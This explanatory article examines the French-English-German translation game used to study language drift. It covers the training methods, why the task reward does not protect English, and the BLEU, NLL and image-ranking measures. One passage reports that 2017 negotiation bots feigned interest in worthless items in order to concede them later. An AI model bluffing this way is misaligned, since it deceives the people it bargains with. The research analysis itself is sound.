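# The French–English–German translation game as a test of language drift

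## What is the translation game, and why was it built?

The translation game is a machine-learning experiment for studying language drift, in which a model's messages move away from the human language it first learned as researchers train it to succeed at a task. The game chains two models that have already learned to translate from human examples. The sender reads a French sentence and writes an English message, which the receiver translates into German. Researchers then train the pair further on the quality of the German alone and check whether the sender's messages are still English. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) introduced the game and found that the messages' measured overlap with human English fell by more than half when nothing in the training protected the English.

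One example caption describes a photograph of an old man. The French reads "un vieil homme vêtu d'une veste noire regarde sur la table". The researchers withhold the human English caption, "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table", from both models during the game and use it afterwards to score the message. After training only to get the German right, the sender turned the French into "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". From this the receiver produced "ein älterer mann in einem schwarzen hemd schaut auf den tisch" (an elderly man in a black shirt looks at the table). The human German caption has a jacket instead of a shirt but is otherwise nearly the same. The receiver's German includes "mann" even though the English message doesn't contain "man".

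### What counts as drift

Linguists have studied drift in human languages since the early twentieth century. They do not necessarily consider it a fault, since speakers adapt to one another and conventions shift. In machine learning, the word usually implies damage. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on communication between artificial agents, describes drift as behaviour that degrades the syntax and semantics of a learned language, and attributes it to combining a supervised language task with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

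That account of the origin is probably a little narrow. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained the sender differently, by passing the error in the final output back through the receiver, but still expected drift. They attribute it to the training goal, because both methods optimise only for the task and so give models no incentive to preserve the language they began with.

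Lu and colleagues also distinguish several forms of drift, following earlier work. Structural drift strips out grammar, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Semantic drift changes what words mean, as in the "old teaching" example above, which they take to stand for an old man. In functional drift, a model's actions don't match its words, as when it agrees to a deal and then carries out a different trade. The translation game is suited to studying structural and semantic drift, but it leaves little room for functional drift because the receiver only translates the message.

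### The negotiation models of 2017

Lee and colleagues cite a precedent from bargaining. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations between people who had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Neither person could see how much the items were worth to the other. Models that learned to imitate these dialogues wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The team therefore had models practise against each other, with the value of the final deal as the reward. When they updated both models during this self-play, the messages diverged from human language.

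The Atlantic published an exchange between two of the models, which Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reprinted. One model repeats "to me" until its line ends, and the other answers with "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. A spokesperson for the laboratory told The Atlantic that such exchanges sometimes still ended in a successful deal, so a researcher who looked only at the deals would have seen nothing wrong.

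In Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*, one of the researchers explained the divergence. The models begin in English because they are first trained to imitate people. After that, he said, there is no particular reason for human language to be the best medium for two bots. His colleague Dhruv Batra compared the result to the jargon of a human community, which outsiders find hard to follow.

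Lewis and colleagues saw the divergence as an obstacle and took steps to avoid it. They kept one of the two models fixed and made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. According to *Deal or no deal*, Facebook's announcement of the work, the purpose was to prevent the algorithm from developing its own language. The paper by Lewis and colleagues gives no figure for the divergence.

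A figure would have been hard to interpret anyway, as it was for the protected models. Lewis and colleagues measured those models' perplexity, roughly their uncertainty about each next word, on human-written messages. It was 5.47 for the model trained by imitation and 5.86 for the one trained on reward, so the reward had moved the second model slightly away from human usage. But Lewis and colleagues pointed out that this could equally reflect different strategic decisions about what to say rather than worse English, since a tougher negotiator can make different demands in good sentences.

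### Why translation

A negotiation has no single correct next utterance to compare a model's message against, and nobody can be sure what the model "meant" to convey. The translation game addresses this problem. The linguist writing at Language Log had the same difficulty interpreting the bots' output. He called the episode an experimental accident and thought there was too little information to tell whether the output had anything like the word and sentence structure of a human language.

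In the translation game, a French sentence fixes the intended meaning of each English message, and a human English translation of that sentence is available for comparison. Researchers can therefore score the English message separately from the final German translation. They usually use BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a machine's output shares with a human reference. German BLEU, computed on the receiver's output, measures success at the task. Researchers also compute English BLEU on the sender's message and interpret a fall in it as language drift. Lee and colleagues argue that navigation, game-playing and dialogue, by contrast, lack either clear measures or easily available natural-language data.

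Lu and colleagues describe the game as a type of sender–receiver game, which they write as a tuple (O, M, A, R), where O is the set of observations, M the set of possible messages, A the set of actions and R the reward.

1. The game draws an observation *o*, here a French caption.
2. The sender produces a message *m* = *s*(*o*), here an English sentence.
3. The receiver, which has only the message, produces an action *a* = *r*(*m*), here a German sentence.
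4. Both models receive the same reward *R*(*o*, *a*), which depends on how well the German fits the human German caption.

The message *m* affects the reward only through the German it leads to, so any string that leads to the same German gets the same reward, whether or not it resembles English.

The translation game is simpler than the negotiation in two ways. The players share one reward, so neither gains by bluffing (Lewis and colleagues had found that their models feigned interest in worthless items in order to concede them later). Each round also has only one message, a restriction that Lu and colleagues chose because it makes the language easier to analyse. A change in bargaining strategy therefore cannot explain a change in the messages during training.

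Simpler games allow even more exact measurement of drift. Lu and colleagues also used one called the Lewis game, named after the philosopher David Lewis. The sender describes an object with five properties, each with five possible values, in an artificial language that has exactly one word for each value. A message can then be scored by counting its correct words. But the language has only 25 words, with no idioms or near-synonyms and no grammar to lose. The translation game measures drift less exactly, but it uses real sentences.

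Translating through a middle language is an old technique called pivot translation, which Lee and colleagues trace back to a 1986 system. The game uses English as the pivot so that there is some English to inspect. The detour has little benefit for translating French into German, since a model that Lee and colleagues trained directly from French to German on the same captions beat every version of the chain.

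Lee and colleagues also capped each English message at the length of its French source. Without this cap, the sender produced excessively long messages, because nothing in the reward encouraged it to stop, and it tended to repeat the same token. BLEU drops as a message grows past its reference, so length alone would have made the scores harder to interpret. The row of tables in the old man's caption looks like repetition that remained under the cap.

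### The two datasets

The models learn to translate on one dataset and play the game on another. Pretraining uses IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks, with French–English pairs for the sender and English–German pairs for the receiver. The sender and receiver then train together on the game in fine-tuning, which uses Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 photographs with captions in several languages. The two datasets do not overlap. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), which reused the game, labels IWSLT "task-agnostic" and Multi30k "task-related", and builds its fine-tuning data from French–German pairs alone.

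A model trained on TED talks is not yet good at captions, so the German can improve simply because the receiver adapts to sentences about dogs and football players, even if the English doesn't change. To separate this from the effect of a changing message, Lee and colleagues included a control in which the sender is frozen and only the receiver continues training.

Multi30k is built on Flickr30k, an existing collection of photographs with five English descriptions each. In *Multi30K*, Elliott, Frank and colleagues (2016) paid professionals to translate one description per photograph into German, 31,014 in all, without seeing the photographs. In *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation*, Elliott, Barrault and colleagues (2017) added French by having twelve crowdworkers translate the English with the photograph and a draft machine translation in view. The French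 sentence that enters the game is therefore a translation of the English caption that the researchers hold back, and the sender's job amounts to recovering that caption.

That makes the held-back caption a good reference, though not a perfect one. Lee and colleagues idealise when they write that the meaning is exactly the same in all the languages. In one Multi30k caption, a girl talks on her phone while "gliding" down a street. The German translator, who could not see that she was on skates, wrote that she was floating along it. A subtler example comes from a related test set, from the 2017 shared task, in which the English caption has a red train "passing" over the water on a bridge and the French translator chose "traverse" (crosses). A sender that translated this as "crosses" would produce good, faithful English but overlap less with the reference. Some innocent differences therefore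 lower English BLEU along with drift, which is one reason to look at how the score changes during training rather than at its absolute level.

Although the 2019 title includes the words "visual grounding", neither the sender nor the receiver ever sees a picture. The plain game uses no images. In some other versions of the experiment, a separate model trained to match captions with photographs scores the English messages, and this score adds to the sender's reward.

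The receiver could not have got "mann" from an image of the old man in the black jacket. Either the two models had come to use "teaching" to mean "man", as Lu and colleagues suppose, or the receiver had learned from thousands of captions that "man" very often follows "old" and filled the gap. We cannot tell which from a single caption. The difference matters because the first explanation means the models gave an English word a new meaning, while the second means only that the sender dropped a word the receiver could guess.

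### Publication history

Lee and colleagues submitted an earlier version of the study for review in 2018 under the title *Countering Language Drift via Grounding*. They published the final paper in November 2019 at EMNLP-IJCNLP, a natural language processing conference in Hong Kong. Cho and Kiela were affiliated with Facebook AI Research, the laboratory that developed the negotiation models.

Other researchers soon used the game to test their own remedies for drift. In 2020, Lu and colleagues described it as specifically designed to assess drift in natural language and used it to test a training procedure that needs no pictures. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* used the same languages and datasets later that year, and states the shared aim of all these studies: to raise the task score without losing the structure of the intermediate English. Further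 groups used the game in 2022 and 2023. Not all of them agreed with the 2019 paper, and one disputed how large the drift is.

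## How are the two agents trained, and why does the reward not protect English?

In the 2019 experiment, the sender and the receiver share one design, a standard translation model of the 2010s. An encoder reads the source sentence, and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Lee and colleagues built each from a single layer of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a sequence step by step and keep a running summary, here of 256 numbers. An attention mechanism gives the decoder access to every source position before it chooses a token, so it doesn't rely on the summary alone.

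Every model in the experiment uses the same list of about 20,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the receiver can take the sender's output directly as its input. The sender can join pieces into strings that aren't real words, and in later runs by Lu and colleagues, senders produced "cfighting" and "acacgame".

Both models translated reasonably well after pretraining. On held-out TED talks, the sender scored 34.05 BLEU from French to English, and the receiver scored 21.94 from English to German.

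### One training step

When the sender reads the French caption about the old man in the black jacket, it writes a message by sampling. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same French sentence can therefore produce different messages.

The receiver reads the message, but at this stage it doesn't have to write any German of its own. Instead, it assigns a probability to the human German caption, one token at a time. If *g* is the German caption and *m* the message, the score is

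log *p*(*g* | *m*) = Σⱼ log *p*(*g*ⱼ | *g*₁ … *g*ⱼ₋₁, *m*)

Lee and colleagues use this number twice. They adjust the receiver to raise it, which is ordinary supervised translation training (cross-entropy) with the sender's message in place of a human source sentence. They also give it to the sender as the reward:

*R* = log *p*(human German caption | message), according to the receiver

*R* would be zero if the receiver were certain of the human caption, and it becomes more negative as the caption becomes less probable. Lee and colleagues did not use BLEU as the reward because it scores a whole set of translations at once. The English caption does not enter the formula, and it did not affect when training ended, since Lee's team stopped each run according to German BLEU on a separate set of captions.

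The score is computed token by token, and the receiver predicts each German word from both the message and the earlier words of the human caption. After "ein alter" (an old), "mann" is a good guess whatever the message contains. The sender therefore loses little by garbling or omitting a word that the receiver could have predicted without it.

### How the reward reaches the sender

Training a neural network normally means adjusting each of its internal numbers slightly in the direction that improves the result. This works for the receiver, because its probabilities change smoothly. The sender's output consists of words, so it can't change smoothly from "man" to "table". It is also infeasible to compute the average reward over all possible messages, because a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens allows about 10⁴³ ten-token messages.

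Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. It samples a message, looks at the reward, and makes the tokens in that message more probable if the reward was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. For a French caption *f* and a message with tokens *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, training tries to maximise

Σₜ [ *a* (*R* − *b*ₜ) log *p*(*m*ₜ | *m*₁ … *m*ₜ₋₁, *f*) + *c* *H*ₜ − *d* (*R* − *b*ₜ)² ]

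summed over all the captions, where *a*, *c* and *d* are weights that the researchers tune.

- The first term does the learning. *b*ₜ is the baseline, a prediction of the reward that a small additional network makes at each position. *R* is a log probability and so practically always negative, which means that without a baseline every sampled message would become less probable. Suppose the baseline is −25. A message that earns −20 then has an advantage of +5, and all its tokens become more likely in that context.
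- *H*ₜ is the entropy of the sender's choice at position *t*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Rewarding entropy keeps the sender trying different words instead of settling too early on one.
- The last term trains the baseline itself, by penalising the squared error of its prediction.

Lee and colleagues add the receiver's score to this and train both models at once. The sender adjusts to how the receiver currently reads its messages, and the receiver adjusts to how the sender currently writes them.

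### The alternative: passing the gradient through the words

With REINFORCE, the sender learns how well a whole message did, but not which word was at fault or what would have worked better. One can get some of that information from the receiver's network by calculating how the receiver's score would change if its input changed slightly. In 2020 Lu and colleagues switched to a method that does this, the Gumbel-softmax straight-through estimator.

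At each position the method adds random noise *g*ₜ, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the log probability of every token in the vocabulary. It then forms

*y*ₜ = softmax( (log *p* + *g*ₜ) / *τ* )

and sends the token with the largest value. (Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, and *τ*, the temperature, sets how sharply the largest score dominates.) Choosing the largest value after adding this kind of noise amounts exactly to sampling from the sender's own probabilities, so the receiver still gets an ordinary message made of discrete tokens. The difference comes in the backward pass, when the training procedure works out how to change the sender. There it treats the message as if the receiver had read the smooth mixture *y*ₜ instead of a single token. The gradient of the receiver's error can then flow through the message into the sender, and it carries information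 about tokens that the sender did not choose.

This gradient is only approximate, because the receiver never read the mixture. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, compared the two methods in a game where a sender describes a picture and a receiver picks it out from 127 others. The REINFORCE estimate is correct on average but varies a lot from sample to sample, while the straight-through estimate is somewhat off on average but much steadier. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates to converge, though it did better when messages were a single symbol long. Havrylov and Titov also found that after 400 updates, the approximate gradient pointed roughly the right way more than 99% of the time.

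The straight-through method works only if the receiver and the training goal are both differentiable, so unlike REINFORCE, it could not directly use BLEU or a human judge's rating as the reward.

The choice of training method seems to matter little for drift, since both train the agents toward the same goal. In the 2022 workshop paper *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues tried both methods in the translation game and found similar results, with the Gumbel version slightly worse.

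### Why any relabelling earns the same reward

Suppose the sender began swapping the words "man" and "table" in its English. If the receiver swapped them back when reading, the German would come out exactly as before, but an English speaker would read about an old table looking at a man instead of an old man looking at a table.

The same holds for any exchange of tokens, however large. Let π be a permutation of the vocabulary, meaning a rule that reassigns the tokens one for one and leaves only the end-of-sentence symbol alone. Given a sender *s* and a receiver *r*, define a new pair by

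*s*′(π(*m*) | *f*) = *s*(*m* | *f*)  and  *r*′(*g* | π(*m*)) = *r*(*g* | *m*)

The new sender writes the relabelled message exactly as often as the old one wrote the original, and the new receiver reads it in the same way. The expected reward for the new pair is

Σ *s*′(π(*m*) | *f*) log *r*′(*g* | π(*m*)) = Σ *s*(*m* | *f*) log *r*(*g* | *m*)

with both sums running over all messages. The right-hand side is the expected reward of the old pair. The other parts of the objective don't help either. Entropy depends only on how large the probabilities are and not on which tokens they belong to. The relabelled messages also have the same lengths and earn the same rewards, so the baseline has the same thing to predict.

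Researchers who study agents that invent their own codes know this symmetry well. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* that permuting the signals and adapting the receiver to match leaves the payoffs unchanged, although a sender from one such pair can't communicate with a receiver from another. Even the 25-word Lewis game has about 10²⁵ equivalent codes, and only one of them is the language the agents were taught.

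Relabelling occurs in practice. In one of the 2019 runs, the sender used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development captions whose English reference contains "child". None of the training data connects the two words, so the models must have learned this usage during the game. For a child sitting on a rock, the sender wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the receiver produced the human German caption word for word. Lu and colleagues found something similar in the Lewis game when they tracked the sender's word for a single property value. The sender favoured the correct word after pretraining but gradually switched to a different one during the game.

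### What the argument leaves out

The relabelling argument shows that the reward gives English no advantage over any other code. But the models already use English after pretraining, and the argument doesn't show that anything pushes them away from it.

In fact the floor isn't quite level. A sender that exchanges "man" and "table" on its own, before the receiver has adapted, gets worse German and a lower reward. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked this out exactly for a game with two observations, two messages and two actions. Let *p* be the probability that the sender uses the right word, and *q* the probability that the receiver acts on a word's natural meaning. The pair succeeds if both follow the natural meanings or if both reverse them, so the expected reward is proportional to

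*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is proportional to *q* − ½, and the slope with respect to *q* is proportional to *p* − ½. A receiver that mostly reads words correctly therefore pushes the sender towards correct use, and a mostly correct sender does the same for the receiver. Jacob and colleagues prove that training ends with the natural meanings if *p* + *q* starts above 1, and with the meanings swapped if it starts below 1. A receiver that is right 70% of the time can drift if its sender is right only 20% of the time, because the sender lowers the receiver's accuracy faster than the receiver raises the sender's. If both start out right more than half the time, the meanings never swap.

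So in this small game, two competent players keep their language, even though the swapped code would earn the same reward. The Lewis game is consistent with this. Lu and colleagues pretrained their models on only ten objects because models pretrained on more solved the game in the original language, which left no drift to study.

Jacob and colleagues study players with one adjustable number each and leave larger games to future work, so it is uncertain how far their result carries over to translation. Still, it suggests that words the sender already translates well should be fairly stable, and that drift should begin with words it translates badly. It also means that the relabelling argument alone probably can't explain the drift in the translation game, since both models start with a working knowledge of English.

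The messages support the same conclusion. A permutation replaces words but keeps the pattern of the sentence, so something else must have turned a normal caption into one that ends in "table table table table table table".

### What might push the English away

Drift could start with the move from talks to captions, because a sender trained on TED talks handles some caption words badly. Yet the move seems to help the English at first. Lu and colleagues give the example of a caption in which a man "drives an old-fashioned red race car". The pretrained sender produced "conducted an old race car", presumably because of the French verb "conduire". After task-only training it produced "a man drives a old race of red race", followed by a row of full stops. The grammar has broken down, but the verb is now right, even though the sender's training included no English captions. The receiver probably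 still processed English well enough to produce better German from "drives" than from "conducted".

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, saw the same sequence across whole runs with larger Transformer models. English BLEU first rose, which they attribute to the models adapting to captions, and then fell. This makes sense if the receiver's knowledge of English initially keeps the sender's messages close to English. That effect can weaken because the receiver keeps learning from whatever the sender writes.

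*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* measures this more directly by comparing two gradients in the sender, one from the German task and one from continued training on the human translations of talks. Early in training the two were at right angles on average, so a step that improved the German neither helped nor harmed the English of the talks. Later they began to point in opposite directions, at the same time as English BLEU on the captions collapsed. The paper suggests that the mismatch between talks and captions, which differ in their word frequencies, could be the cause.

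That is the best evidence for an actual push, but it has weaknesses. Two unrelated gradients in a network with millions of adjustable numbers will be nearly at right angles anyway, so the early result is hard to interpret. The later opposition could be a consequence of the collapse rather than its cause, and the study describes the mechanism as unclear. The measurements also come from runs in which the sender kept training on human translations during the game (supervised self-play, or S2P), not from task-only training.

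Noise may also cause drift. REINFORCE gives every token in a message the same credit, so if the sender happens to write "teaching" for "man" in a message that otherwise does well, training reinforces "teaching" too. The receiver also learns to translate that message correctly. These accidents are random, but they need not cancel out, because far more changes make a message less like English than more like it. In the 2022 workshop paper, Noukhovitch and colleagues call drift "a problem of noisy optimization". They suspect that earlier studies trained for too long, and that once the German translations had stopped improving, further updates only added drift.

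The noise peculiar to REINFORCE can't be the whole explanation, because the senders that Lu and colleagues trained with the steadier Gumbel estimator also drifted. A result from their Lewis game does support the broader idea. When they raised the temperature *τ* from 1 to 10, plain Gumbel training ended with lower scores for both language and task. As Havrylov and Titov note, the temperature affects only the gradient, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which word scores highest. Lu and colleagues describe the temperature as a control on exploration, but a cruder gradient was apparently enough to make the drift worse.

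The entropy bonus may add to the drift. Wherever the pretrained sender is nearly certain of the right word, the bonus favours moving probability to other words. Lu and colleagues tested this indirectly by adding a penalty for diverging from an English language model, which is mathematically equivalent to a reward for probable English plus an entropy bonus. The full penalty made both the German and the English worse than no penalty did, but both were better when the entropy part was removed. The bonus can evidently do harm, but drift doesn't depend on it, since their plain Gumbel runs drifted while training on the task alone.

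Repetition might also help communication, a possibility Lee and colleagues mention. A plausible reason is that the sender picks its words partly at random, so sending a word twice gives the receiver a second chance if one copy is wrong. Havrylov and Titov found that their models learned faster with the Gumbel estimator when messages could be longer, which is consistent with this idea. But nobody in these studies tested whether "sitting sitting on on" helped the receiver or just did no harm.

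### Why the 2019 study capped message length

A translation model ends a sentence by producing an end-of-sentence symbol. The receiver learns where to put it because every human German caption ends with one. The sender gets no such examples during the game, and extra tokens don't lower its reward as long as the receiver can ignore them. The entropy bonus probably makes this worse, since it discourages the sender from being certain even where the sentence should stop. Lu and colleagues allowed messages of up to 40 tokens in most of their runs, and their sender trained only on the task filled the space with full stops, as in "a nice baby smiles of another child......".

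A penalty for each token would encourage the sender to end its messages sooner, but not to write them in English. Bullard and colleagues show that when some signals take more effort to send than others and some meanings are more common than others, the best code assigns the signals that take the least effort to the most common meanings. English doesn't follow that rule exactly, so a sender under such a penalty might well abbreviate.

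Lee and colleagues instead relied on their cap at the length of the French source to keep padding from distorting English BLEU. If a sender wrote a perfect ten-word caption and then added "table" ten times, at most about half of the words would match, and the score would drop steeply even though the caption was intact. They argue that, with length controlled, a fall in English BLEU must mean that the language has drifted.

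That is a little too strong, because a sender can still fill the space it has with useless words. The message about the old man is thirteen words long, roughly the length of the French, and six of those words are "table". The cap shortens the repetition at the end of a message but doesn't train the sender to stop. Lu and colleagues, who regard the cap as a strong constraint itself, found that it slowed the drift but did not prevent it. They left it out of their main runs, so the English scores of their task-only sender are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

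## What does each measure compute?

Researchers have used five main measures on the translation game. One scores the German at the end of the chain, and the other four score the sender's English.

| Measure | Text that gets the score | Standard of comparison | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| German BLEU | the receiver's German | the human German caption | higher |
| English BLEU | the sender's message | the human English caption | higher |
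| NLL | the sender's message | a separate English language model | lower |
| R1 | the sender's message | the photograph, through an image-ranking model | higher |
| RealNLL | the human English caption | the sender's own probabilities | lower |

Lee and colleagues reported the two BLEU scores and NLL. Lu and colleagues added R1, and *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* added RealNLL. In 2022 Noukhovitch and colleagues reported only BLEU scores, including one for the receiver's translations of human-written English, to check for receiver drift.

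### BLEU

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the precision *p*ₙ is the share of the machine's n-grams that also occur in the human reference. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013), which tests variants of the score against human judgements, gives the standard formula:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^(1/4)

The bracketed part, with its exponent, is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of an output that is shorter than its reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

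This invented example is a tidier version of the "punk" messages from 2019. The human caption is "a child sitting on a rock ." and the sender writes "a punk sitting on a rock .", where the full stop counts as a token.

- Six of the seven single tokens match.
- Four of the six pairs match, since "a punk" and "punk sitting" do not.
- Three of the five triples match.
- Two of the four runs of four match.

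The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty, and the score is (6/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4)^(1/4) = 0.64, or 64 BLEU. A single wrong word lowers the score by more than a third because no n-gram that contains it can match the reference.

Suppose the sender writes "a kid sitting on a rock ." instead. Every count is the same, so this message also scores 64. An English speaker would accept "kid" but be misled by "punk", and English BLEU can't distinguish a synonym from a private code word.

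The precisions are clipped, meaning that an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. This keeps repeated words from inflating the precision. For example, the message about the old man in the black jacket contains "table" six times. Eleven of its thirteen tokens occur in the human caption, so its precision would be 85% without clipping. With clipping, only one "table" counts, and the precision drops to 6/13, or 46%.

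The brevity penalty deals with the opposite trick, writing only the words one is sure of. If the output has *c* tokens and the reference has *r*, then

BP = exp(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* is smaller than *r*, and 1 otherwise

The message "sitting on a rock ." has perfect precision at every n-gram length. It has five tokens and the reference has seven, so its brevity penalty is exp(1 − 7/5) = 0.67 and its BLEU score is 67. That is slightly higher than the score for the message with "kid", even though "sitting on a rock ." doesn't mention the child.

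BLEU also gives no extra weight to the words that carry the meaning. The message "child sitting on rock ." is easy to understand and has lost only its two articles. But it shares no run of four tokens with the reference, so *p*₄ is zero, which makes the whole score zero. Dropping "a" twice can therefore lower the score of a single sentence far more than replacing "child" with "punk".

Zeros like this are common in short texts. The message about the old man also scores zero on its own, as does the receiver's German translation of it. The receiver wrote "älterer" for "alter" and "schaut" for "blickt". These variations are harmless, but together with the shirt they leave no matching run of four words. The score isn't much use because it gives zero to both a badly garbled English sentence and a decent German one.

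For this reason BLEU adds up the matches, totals and lengths over a whole set of captions before dividing. If we pool the "punk" message with the old man's message, the precisions become 12/20, 6/18, 4/16 and 2/14, and the pair scores 29. In practice the set has about a thousand captions, so the zeros disappear, but the score describes the set and not any single message in it. An English BLEU of 29 could come from mediocre messages throughout or from a mixture of good and hopeless ones.

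German BLEU, the task score, applies the same formula to the receiver's output. In training the receiver is given the human caption's earlier words, but here it continues from its own, so an early mistake can lead to further ones. The score is therefore close to what the models are trained for, but not identical.

Good translations can score well below 100 on both German and English BLEU, because harmless differences from the single human reference lower the score. For German, Lee and colleagues took 30.73 as their upper bound, which was the score of a model of the same design that they trained to translate captions directly. A German BLEU in the high twenties is therefore near the best they thought possible with their data. The pretrained sender's English BLEU on captions was 27.18 in their study, 29.39 in that of Lu and colleagues and 32.6 in that of Noukhovitch and colleagues.

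It would be a mistake to rank the three senders by these numbers. Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They used sacreBLEU, a standard scoring tool, on ordinary text, while the earlier groups wrote their own scoring code and applied it to text that they had already split into tokens. Such details can matter a lot. If a script treated "rock." as one token instead of two, our "punk" message would score 54 instead of 64, with no change in the English. (Noukhovitch and colleagues think better pretraining and preprocessing also explain much of their higher starting point.)

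Changes within one study are safer to interpret than differences between studies, because the same code scores the sender before and after the game. Noukhovitch and colleagues also add the English and German BLEU scores, which gives a convenient single figure but assumes that a point of BLEU matters equally in both languages.

### NLL: how ordinary the messages look

The next measure needs no reference caption. It uses a language model, a network that has learned from a large body of English to predict each token from the ones before it. If *q* is the language model's probability and the message *m* has *T* tokens, the negative log-likelihood is

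NLL(*m*) = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *q*(*m*ₜ | *m*₁ … *m*ₜ₋₁)

The value is zero if the language model predicts every token with certainty, and it has no upper limit. Lu and colleagues report 2.49 for their pretrained sender. They don't explicitly say that this is an average over tokens, but a total of 2.49 for a whole sentence would mean that the language model gave that exact sentence a probability of 8%, which is hardly possible. As an average per token, in natural logarithms, 2.49 means the language model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among twelve equally likely tokens each time.

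NLL should rise when the sender scrambles its word order, repeats itself or joins pieces of words into strings like "acacgame". Lu and colleagues use it as their measure of structural drift.

The NLL depends on the language model's training data. For their learning curves, Lee and colleagues used a model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lu and colleagues trained theirs on the captions of MS COCO, another set of photographs with English descriptions. The NLLs from 2019 and 2020 are therefore not comparable.

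The language model's training text can even affect whether NLL rises or falls. As the sender moves from talks to captions and picks up phrases like "a man in a red shirt", a model trained only on captions will assign its messages higher probability, even if the grammar is no better. A model trained on Wikipedia will probably show a smaller increase. If NLL under the caption model falls below its starting value, some of the improvement may come from the change in style.

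The larger limitation is that the NLL formula doesn't include the French sentence. In Lee and colleagues' example, the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion". "Floopy globber" would have a high NLL because it is bad English, but "Democracy is a political system" would have a low NLL because it is good English, even though it has nothing to do with elephants. A sender could get a very low NLL by writing the same common sentence for every caption.

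A private code word affects NLL only if it is unusual. Suppose the language model gives "child" a probability of 2% after "a", and "punk" 0.01%. If the other probabilities stay the same, replacing "child" with "punk" raises the NLL of our seven-token message by log(200)/7, or about 0.76. A correct but equally rare word would raise it just as much. If the sender exchanged "man" and "woman" throughout, NLL would hardly change, because both words are common in captions and occur in similar places.

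### R1: whether the message picks out the right picture

R1 measures whether a message can be matched to the right photograph. Every caption in Multi30k belongs to a photograph, and a message that still describes the scene should lead to the right one. Lu and colleagues trained an image ranker to do the matching, based on *VSE++* (Faghri, Fleet and colleagues, 2017).

The ranker turns pictures and sentences into points in one shared space. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, summarises the picture as a list of 2,048 numbers, and a GRU summarises the sentence. Two further layers map both summaries into the shared space and scale them to length one. The similarity *s*(*i*, *c*) of picture *i* and caption *c* is the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1.

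Training consists of pulling each picture towards its own caption and away from others. Faghri and colleagues do this by minimising

ℓ(*i*, *c*) = [*a* + *s*(*i*, *c*′) − *s*(*i*, *c*)]₊ + [*a* + *s*(*i*′, *c*) − *s*(*i*, *c*)]₊

where [*x*]₊ stands for *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here *c*′ is the wrong caption most similar to the picture, *i*′ is the wrong picture most similar to the caption, and *a* is a safety margin. To take some invented values, let the margin be 0.2 and the similarity of the true pair 0.6. If the closest wrong caption has a similarity of 0.5, it is inside the margin and adds 0.1 to the loss. If the closest wrong picture has a similarity of 0.3, it adds nothing, and training leaves it alone.

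Earlier rankers added up the violations from all the wrong pictures and captions. Faghri and colleagues argue that many small violations can then outweigh one large one, even though a single close competitor can push the right picture out of first place. They search for that competitor only within each training batch, partly to save computation. On Flickr30k, the photograph collection behind Multi30k, their change kept the same image network and raised the share of captions that retrieved the right picture first from 23.3% to 32.3%.

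*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* specifies the training data for its ranker as the Multi30k captions and the Flickr30k photographs. The ranker thus learns only from what people wrote, and the sender can't teach it a new meaning for "punk" during the game. (That changes little when researchers put such a ranker into the sender's reward, except that R1 is then no longer an independent check.)

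To compute R1, Lu and colleagues gave the ranker a message from the sender and 20 photographs, the right one and 19 distractors. R1 is the percentage of messages for which the ranker placed the right photograph first. The pretrained sender scored 21.9%, while random guessing would score 5%.

It is hard to say how bad that is without knowing the ranker's R1 on the human captions, which would serve as a ceiling. Neither Lu and colleagues nor *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* reports it, so only the floor is known.

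The results of Faghri and colleagues suggest a rough ceiling. With human captions and 1,000 candidate photographs, the right picture ranked first for 32.3% of captions, rising to 39.6% when they also trained the image network. Twenty candidates make a much easier test, because a picture that ranks first among 1,000 will also rank first among any 20 of them. Many near misses would succeed too, since the right picture was in the top ten for 72.1% of the captions, and 19 randomly drawn distractors will usually include none of the few that ranked above it. With 20 candidates, these results imply a score of at least 68% for human captions, or at least 62% with the older training loss.

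Next to that, 21.9% looks very low. One possible reason is the sender's English. Before the game, some of its messages were badly wrong, such as "a man named after a rock man" for a man climbing a rock wall. Others were close to the human caption, such as "a nice baby smiles at another child", where the human wrote that a cute baby "is smiling". The ranker may also have been much weaker than the one in *VSE++*, or the distractors may have been unusually similar to the right picture. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the distractors. If the ranker often fails on good English, R1 will understate how much a sender loses when its English gets worse.

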